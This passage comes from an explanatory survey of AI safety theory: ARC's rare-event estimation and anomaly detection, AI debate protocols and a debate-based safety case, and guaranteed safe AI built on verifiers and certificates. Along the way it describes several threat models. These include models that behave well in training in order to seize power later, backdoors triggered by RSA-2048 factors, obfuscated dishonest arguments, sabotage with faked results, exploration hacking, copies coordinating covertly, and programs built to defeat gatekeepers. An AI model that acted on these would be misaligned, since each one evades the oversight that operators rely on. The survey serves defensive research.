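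This idea remains much less developed. Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discusses the obstacles in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* and two companion posts. He objects that a model may also produce an honest answer to an unfamiliar question in a new way, so the detector would need to tell harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. And if a model behaved well throughout training only in order to gain power later, it would be acting for its usual reason when it seized power, so the detector would find nothing unusual.

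### Rare outputs of language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often small language models would produce a particular word fragment in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The models were given random inputs of a particular kind, such as imitation English, Spanish or computer code. The table gives each method's average error over eight kinds of input for two of the models (lower is better).

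| Method | How it works | Error, first model | Error, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Gives every rare fragment the same probability | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian fit | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the fragment's score and the top score | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Quadratic decomposition | Splits the model's internal values into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent | 3.8 | 4.9 |
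| Importance sampling, by gradients | Uses slopes to make promising inputs more common | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Importance sampling, by random search | Changes inputs step by step towards promising ones | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common, then corrects the estimate for the difference. If a search makes a triggering input 1,000 times more common than usual, each hit counts as a thousandth of a hit. The quadratic decomposition relies on the presumption of independence to combine parts from different inputs. 1,000 ordinary inputs give 1,000 versions of each of two parts, and so a million combinations. Some of these may produce the rare fragment even if none of the inputs did.

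Importance sampling did better on average, though Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* notes that white-box methods, which use a network's internals, still beat naive sampling. Importance sampling is weak for the safety problem because it requires finding an input that triggers the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search often finds none, and the estimate is then zero. Extrapolating from internal values tends to overestimate rare events. The method makes the parts uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, although $x$ determines $x^2$.

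The same paper proposes reaching a rare event in stages. If one in ten of the inputs that reach each stage passes it, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The paper also introduces a scoring rule for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude.

### Matching random sampling

For years ARC lacked a standard for judging whether a heuristic estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted plain random sampling as the standard. Its matching sampling principle conjectures that for every network design there is a "mechanistic" estimator, one that works from the structure of the network, which is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator receives an explanation $\pi$ that is at most proportional in length to the list of weights $\theta$. In the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, it must achieve

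$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(\mathbb G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big],$$

where $M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output. The right-hand side is the average squared error of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The random context $c$ prevents cheating, because without it the explanation could simply state the answer. The principle isn't yet a precise conjecture, since ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

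By late 2025 ARC had methods that competed with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of many random planes. The most important result so far concerns neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons, which are simple chains of layers, when their weights are random and their inputs are drawn from bell curves.

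A single neuron's average output can be calculated from its weights instead of estimated by sampling. Suppose a neuron takes two independent inputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. It multiplies them by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so the neuron's average output is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx1.99$. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 would take roughly 85,000 samples.

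Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer exactly follow bell curves. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve.

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Use the layer's weights to calculate how multiplying by them changes the cumulants.
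3. Approximate the effect of the layer's curve, and drop most of the information above some order $K$.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read off the average output.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial curves, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width $n$ if the target error is small enough. The guarantee holds on average over random weights.

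Their experiments used networks up to 256 neurons wide and established the right answers with about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling at the highest order tested.

The advantage grew for rare events. For four-layer networks, with a budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities of roughly two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same budget would miss such an event 99% of the time, and a single occurrence would make the estimate about 100 times too high. ARC hopes to train networks against estimates like these, so that a model learns to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training. In a first test, Wu and colleagues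 successfully trained a small network to imitate another using only the estimates. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

### A contest over depth

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose work on random networks has support from Britain's Alignment Project, then offered prizes for better estimation methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first scored phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

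These were much cleverer than drawing inputs at random. A contestant who blogs as jamesrahenry describes entries that ran the network on 66,048 carefully spaced directions, and others that used most of their computation on neurons whose behaviour was uncertain. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula-based method with the exact value, and found that even this version would have placed only about fifth.

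The result counts against ARC's expectation for deep networks of moderate width, where its own methods were already known to be weak. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the methods' error grows with depth and shrinks with width, in proportion to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ layers of $n$ neurons. To make ARC's approach more competitive in the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. This reduces $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, which would make the error 64 times smaller with $K=2$. Success in that phase would therefore be little evidence of how well the approach handles depth.

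### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries about trained networks, since random weights contain no plans or tricks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) provides trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a test. One family takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these that ARC analysed has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. From the signs and sizes of its weights, the researchers worked out that it gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong, which matches its measured performance. They also measured how much coincidence their explanation relied on, counting each yes-or-no check as one bit of surprise. Checking signs and sizes added 14 bits, comparing some coefficients added 4, and finding two pairs of coefficients equal to within one part in 2,048 added 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training needed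 to select the network, so they consider the network fully understood.

A network with 32 parameters took much more work, but ARC thinks it more or less understands that network. ARC has failed with a network of 432 parameters. It identified what several neurons compute and even built a better network by hand, but it couldn't use this to estimate the trained network's 95.3% accuracy in a way that competes with sampling.

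### Objections and ARC's replies

The plainest reason for doubt is the gap between 432 parameters and the trillions in a leading model. ARC replies that it wants an algorithm, rather than people, to explain large networks. The algorithm would build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself, and the explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that, given a formal measure of how good an explanation is, finding a good explanation becomes a search problem with a clear objective. But ARC still lacks a general measure of this kind for trained networks.

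A search with a fixed objective would also partly address the problem of selective arguments, because nobody would be choosing arguments to reach a preferred conclusion. Counting surprise helps too, since it penalises an explanation for each convenient coincidence. Neither guarantees that an estimate is correct, as a proof would. ARC accepts this, and even allows explanations that the estimator cannot verify, requiring only accuracy on average over the randomness of training. That is weaker than what Gross and colleagues proved, and a safety engineer would need some assurance that her network isn't an exception.

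Some exceptions might be deliberate. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with feasible computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting them wouldn't help. Winer proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. Matolcsi gives another example, a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Random inputs would contain the factors so rarely that an accurate estimate of the chance of misbehaviour would be practically zero, and a search for dangerous inputs couldn't find them. But somebody might factor the number after the model's release and could then trigger the misbehaviour.

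Real data pose a further difficulty, because analysing a network can't show how often people ask for help with homework. Winer would learn such facts from samples, on the grounds that nature, unlike the model, hasn't been optimized to fool anyone. Relying on samples is reasonable for data that people produce, but less so now that AI systems write much of what other AI systems read.

Other groups have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Christiano, by contrast, returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation,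 but he puts the chance that finding these explanations is tractable below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

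## Debate: a weaker judge checks a stronger system

Unlike ARC's estimates, debate doesn't need a network's weights, because the judge relies on what two AI systems say against each other. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two systems argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

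Researchers have since looked for rules under which the claim is provably true. They use complexity theory, the study of what computers can work out or check with limited time and memory.

### Ten additions instead of a thousand

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, have a list of 1,024 numbers. A judge wants the total but only has time to do a few additions and look at one number.

1. Alice states the total, the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512. The judge checks that the two sums add up to the total.
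2. Bob picks the half whose sum he says is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half into two sets of 256 and states their sums. The judge checks the addition again, and Bob picks again.
4. After ten rounds one number is left. The judge looks it up and compares it with what Alice said.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two sums must be wrong. Bob can keep choosing a wrong one until the judge looks up the last number and catches her. If the total is right, Alice can give true sums throughout, and the judge will find no error whichever sums Bob picks. The judge does ten additions instead of 1,023, and a list of a million numbers would need about twenty.

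Irving and colleagues also give an everyday example. The judge asks where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not the many others about beaches and weather. If both debaters choose their best arguments, this line is evidence of how all the others would have ended.

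### How far a judge can reach

To find out how much debate could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Which questions this judge can settle depends on the help it gets.

| Help for the judge | Class | Questions in the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Those the judge can answer alone, such as whether a list is in order |
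| One AI system | NP | Those where a "yes" has a short proof, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution |
| Two debaters | PSPACE | Those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a Go-like game with a limit on moves |
| Two debaters with cross-examination | NEXP | Those where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long |

The theorem about PSPACE is that for any problem in this class, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. It follows quickly from a known result, that every PSPACE question $q$ can be put in the form

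$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots),$$

that is, "there is a statement $x_0$ such that for every reply $x_1$ there is a statement $x_2$ …, after which $H$ accepts". Alice chooses the statements and Bob the replies. If the answer is "yes", Alice has a winning response to everything Bob can say, and if it is "no", Bob has one to everything Alice can say. In the case of Go, they debate who wins by playing the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

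The theorem assumes optimal play, which may require unlimited computing power, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy that shows a weak judge need not limit what training can achieve.

Human debaters soon ran into trouble with ambiguous words. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe physics debates held at OpenAI in 2019. One was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one step and the ice plus the air in another. Each step was defensible on its own, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch.

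Their remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which has no information about which step is now under attack. If the copies always give the same meaning, one of the steps is false. If they give different meanings, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Cross-examination also raises the theoretical limit from PSPACE to NEXP, because consistent answers commit the opponent to every line of a proof, even one too long to write out. For a question of 100 symbols, a proof could have $2^{100}$ lines, about $10^{30}$, but the honest debater can find a false line and show the judge only that.

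### Errors that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that even with cross-examination, a dishonest debater in the physics debates could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, the unfactored number in Matolcsi's example. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. He would be in the same position in the addition game if he knew that the total was wrong but couldn't add up either half. If only one number were wrong and he guessed at every round, he would reach it once in 1,024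 debates.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which looked just like honest ones. A dishonest debater can construct such an argument by choosing a subclaim that has about an even chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong, and arguing that it supports the answer. After doing this many times, the debater probably has several false assumptions to build on, but doesn't know which they are.

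The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, since honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments and already had about 30 claims in each. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims can be only about 74% sure that all of them hold.

They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust debate only on questions in a class called MA. Each of these questions has a proof of polynomial length that a checker who makes some random choices can confirm with high probability. The theorems about unlimited debaters had seemed to cover many more questions.

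### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by requiring a complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can point to any bad step, and the judge examines only that step. They proved, under suitable assumptions, that the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so a person could supervise the drafting of a huge contract by judging a fixed number of sentences. They also formalized in Lean their main theorem about human judgements that vary at random.

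The theorem requires the AI to be able to produce such an argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may be infeasible. An AI system's own reasoning might be short, while the length of a version that people could check might be some power of the original length. If it were the cube, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. Debaters could then explore only part of the argument, as in the addition game, which would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

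*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single AI system, with no opponent, proves its answer to a verifier who can consult human judgement. These protocols have to be limited to certain kinds of computation, because the classic theorems about single provers fail in general once a computation depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had turned to competition for the same reason.

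### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate but no longer ask Bob to find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
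4. If she named the direction of an error correctly, she gains in proportion to its size, and Bob loses the same amount. If she got it wrong, she pays him.

Each round tests Bob's earlier probability against the one his newer probabilities imply, except the last, which tests it against human judgement. Alice also gets a reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's opening estimate.

Suppose Alice again claims that a number is prime, and splits the possible factors into four ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each of her four claims a probability of 3/4. If Alice doesn't know either, the claim she picks is true three times in four. Saying "too low" gains her 1/4 when the claim is true and costs her 3/4 when it is false. Her average gain is

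$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac14-\tfrac14\times\tfrac34=0,$$

and saying "too high" does no better. She also earns nothing at the start, because Bob, who ran the fast test, gave "prime" a probability of zero. Hiding the error no longer pays.

The first of the general theorem's two parts concerns a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, some Bob with not much more computation than she has can limit her average winnings by giving probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. The computation Bob needs grows with the number $q$ of subclaims per step, by a factor of about $2^{3q}$. That is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice must use only a few at a time. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but training still has to find it.

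The other part is that an honest Alice can win, whatever Bob does. This requires two assumptions about her argument, which must hold for nearly all questions:

- **Provability.** Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up.
- **Stability.** If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being changed from its true value, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\,\varepsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$.

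If a conclusion needs both of two true subclaims, an error in either overturns it, and $\rho=2$. If it rests on three true findings and any two would be enough, only errors in at least two of them overturn it, and $\rho=1.5$. Getting a useful training signal takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates of $d$ rounds, so the difference grows with each round. For ten rounds, that is about 1,000 debates in the first case and 58 in the second. The method therefore suits conclusions with overlapping evidence, such as those of empirical science. A mathematical proof can fail at any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims with Lean instead.

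When an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't benefit. This makes the method less useful but no less safe. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict in any one debate may be wrong.

An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as co-authors for the version dated July 2026.

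### Tests with people and language models

The 2018 paper included one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when the pixels were chosen by two debaters, who could see the whole image and couldn't lie about a pixel. Later experiments with text also found that debate helped judges who had less information than the debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that this hadn't carried over to tests where the judge had nearly as much information as the debaters. That is a serious limitation, because a person judging a superhuman system may have all the documents and still not understand the argument.

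*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise to judge. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and people who were highly confident afterwards were more often right. On related subtopics, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value of 1.0 provides no statistical evidence for that. The gain on the main questions is real but modest compared with the goal of Barnes and colleagues, who wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after ten minutes of reading because honesty should have a clear, systematic advantage.

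In more than 40 further experiments, weaker language models replaced the human judges. Most settings showed no comparable gain, and the effects ranged from significant improvements to declines. These results matter because people can't judge every debate in a large training run, so Irving and colleagues had planned to train models to predict the human verdict in most of them.

These experiments test whether a judge learns from a debate, whereas Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether AI systems learn to debate well. They trained small Llama language models as prover and estimator on questions about passages several thousand words long, with larger models checking the final claims. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. Models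 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either, and the 8-billion model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but their results don't establish that. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely relevant to the claim they were meant to support, so the model may have been too weak for the task. The debates were also shallow, and none of the tests involved deliberately obfuscated arguments. The study does show that a theorem about the best strategies doesn't make them easy to learn.

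### A safety case with gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketched one that combines theorems about debate with experiments. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI system that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The staff then reset the data centre. The danger they analyse in detail is sabotage, such as faked results.

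The developers would train the system by debate and go on debating and retraining while they use it. A theorem like the one about prover-estimator debate would show that the best strategies in the game are mostly honest, if its assumptions hold. Several other steps have no theorem behind them:

- **Training reaches the optimum.** It might stall at a worse strategy. The system might also avoid trying certain good arguments, so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Nobody knows how to rule this out. The proposed remedies include explanations of the kind ARC seeks and the susceptibilities from singular learning theory.
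- **The judge's errors are bounded.** Random mistakes should average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit a consistent bias. The plan also relies on a model that imitates human judges, and that model might misrepresent them on purpose.
- **Real arguments are stable.** Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence on this point blank.
- **Good behaviour lasts in deployment.** A system might behave well only during training. Continued retraining would correct it, but only after some bad actions, so the plan works only where a few bad actions can't do great harm.

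For the last of these, the developers would have to show that sabotage requires more bad actions than the system is likely to take in one run. If one action in 1,000 is bad and a run has 2,000 actions, the average run contains two bad actions, which may be too few for a convincing fake. But the average would be the same if 99 runs in 100 had no bad actions and the other had 200. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to stop separate runs from coordinating, but acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

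Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could again use one word in two senses. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will combine the two methods. They say that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

Some safety engineers have a more basic objection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases borrow the name from industries such as defence and aviation but not enough of the practice. Engineers in those industries use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify a finished system. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most, since the sketch prescribes how to train the system and retrain it in use, but it works through only one hazard.

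### Paying for the missing mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025, and its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, which lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the backers. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million (Capacity, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026). *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

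The scope is wider than debate. Projects must help either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, or to design systems that don't attempt them, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* explains. The funded work spans mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Probabilistic Methods*, one part of the research agenda, the institute asks for three kinds of mathematics:

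- ways to estimate the probability of rare failures, including new methods for the tests that Wu and Hilton devised;
- Bayesian methods for AI systems that keep track of their own uncertainty and can report it;
- logic and category theory, a general theory of mathematical structures, for turning informal reasoning into numbered claims and defined terms that people or software can check.

Progress on the last of these could help debate directly, because defined terms would leave a dishonest debater less room for ambiguity.

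Irving has since left the institute. With other members of its alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, he founded Resolution, which aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to automate much of its research. Its founders expect theory to show which automated research is worth pursuing, and write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Proofs currently seem less valuable than that for debate. The theorem about prover-estimator debate had to be corrected, and experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge such debates and whether AI systems can learn to conduct them.

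## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

Debate leaves the final decision to a judge, who may be wrong, while guaranteed safe AI leaves it to a proof checker. The AI system must submit a proof that a proposed action or program is safe, and the proposal goes ahead only if the checker accepts the proof. The checker can be simple even when the AI system is much cleverer than its overseers, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the world, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that description is.

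Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a version of this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They wanted to build computers from parts that each come with a proof of compliance, starting with sensors and memory chips, and to have the hardware run only programs with such a proof. They argued that even a very clever AI system can't do what is provably impossible. Both then co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple, Bengio and others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gave the agenda its name and also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

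### World model, specification and verifier

The design has three components:

- **World model.** For a self-driving car, this covers the car itself, other road users, the road and the weather.
- **Specification.** This might require that the car never hits anyone.
- **Verifier.** This produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

The specification can apply to the car as a whole, so nobody needs to define formally what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian. The system also has to be able to satisfy the specification completely. Once a car has met its limit on collisions, it gains nothing by reducing them further, whereas a system that maximises a reward always has an incentive to get more.

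*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The table gives three examples of each.

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
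| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest listing what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the certificate to hold for every action on the list. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents handle uncertainty similarly. A longer list makes the guarantee stronger but harder to achieve. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might never be able to move.

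Monitors check the model's assumptions while the system runs. If an assumption fails, a backup controller takes over. It meets fewer safety rules but relies on weaker assumptions.

The verifier can check individual outputs without anyone understanding the network that produced them. This avoids a problem Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised in a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools to handle usefully.

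### How small errors add up

Suppose an AI system will take 100 steps, and its operators accept a total risk of harm of 1 in 1,000. The verifier proves that in the world model, each step has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm. The chance that at least one step causes harm is no more than the sum of these chances:

$$100\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

The system meets the limit exactly, and this holds even if the risks at different steps are connected.

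Now suppose that at each step there is also a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that the world model is wrong in a way that leads to harm. The bound becomes

$$100\times\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)=\frac{11}{1{,}000},$$

or 1.1 in 100, which is eleven times the limit. A better verifier would hardly help. If it proved that harm was impossible in the model, the bound would still be 1 in 100, because nearly all of the risk comes from the model.

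*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a similar formula for a system that provably never violates its specification in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the system should meet the specification for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000.

### Certificates

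A certificate doesn't have to trace every possible future. Suppose a drone is hovering between its dock and a wall 100 metres away. Each gust of wind moves it one metre towards the dock or the wall, with equal probability, and the drone is safe once it reaches the dock. Let $x$ be its distance from the dock in metres, and let

$$V(x)=\frac{x}{100}.$$

This function is never negative, equals 1 at the wall, and on average stays the same after a gust. For any function with these properties, the starting value is an upper limit on the chance of ever reaching the wall. A drone that starts one metre from the dock therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the wall, however long it hovers.

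Finding such a function for a power grid may be very hard, but an AI system can search for it. The checker only has to confirm that the function has the required properties, so nobody needs to trust the system that found it. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, relies on certificates of this kind, including some that are trained neural networks.

The drone example also shows how sensitive a guarantee can be to errors in its model. If 51% of gusts blow towards the wall, the chance of hitting it is about 4 in 100. An error of one percentage point in the model quadruples the risk, even though the proof is correct.

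### Bengio's bound on the probability of harm

Often nobody knows which world model is right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an approach that gives each of many theories of the world a probability based on the data. Bengio has developed this approach further. Exact calculation with Bayes's rule is usually infeasible, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The result is an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm. This is weaker than a proof because the estimate is certain to be right only in the limit of infinite computation.

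Averaging over the theories isn't enough. Suppose one theory has probability 0.99 and gives an action a one in a million chance of causing harm. Another has probability 0.01 and gives the action a 1 in 20 chance. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. But if the second theory is true, the action is fifty times more dangerous than the limit allows. What the average does guarantee is

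$$P(\text{harm}\mid T^*)\;\le\;\frac{\text{average probability of harm}}{P(T^*\mid \text{data})},$$

where $T^*$ is the true theory. In the example, dividing 1 in 2,000 by 0.01 gives the correct 1 in 20.

A more cautious gatekeeper would block any action that is dangerous under at least one reasonably probable theory, but it would also block many harmless actions. Neither rule is reliable if the true theory is missing from the list, the problem that led Kosoy to infra-Bayesianism.

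### What no checker can do

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier can't decide everything. The logician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program which kind it is. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the reason with a gatekeeper who must stop programs from opening a safe.

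1. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program will ever open the safe.
2. Take any program $M$, and write a new one that runs $M$ and, if $M$ finishes, opens the safe.
3. The new program opens the safe exactly when $M$ finishes.
4. The algorithm could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

Another example is a program that checks the even numbers above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true.

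Pérez-Acle also asks which verdicts a gatekeeper could support with machine-checkable evidence. A record of a program's run can prove that it opened the safe, but no system of checkable evidence can certify every program that never opens it. For the rule "always answer eventually", no such system can cover all the programs that follow the rule or all those that break it, because a customer who is still waiting might get an answer later.

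With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program until time is up. No shortcut always works, however, because a program could calculate the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite. A gatekeeper that is never wrong must therefore sometimes take nearly as long as the program is allowed to run. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare unless somebody constructs them deliberately. This is only mildly reassuring, because a hostile AI system might construct them.

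Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to finite systems and to AI systems that rewrite themselves. Real computers are finite, and one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle despite Rice's theorem, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can confirm every property that holds in all finite systems. When AI systems rewrite themselves, no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

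### Programs that come with their own proofs

Omohundro responds to results of this kind by arguing that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design software to be verifiable. Whoever writes a program must also supply a proof that it is safe, and the gatekeeper rejects any program without one.

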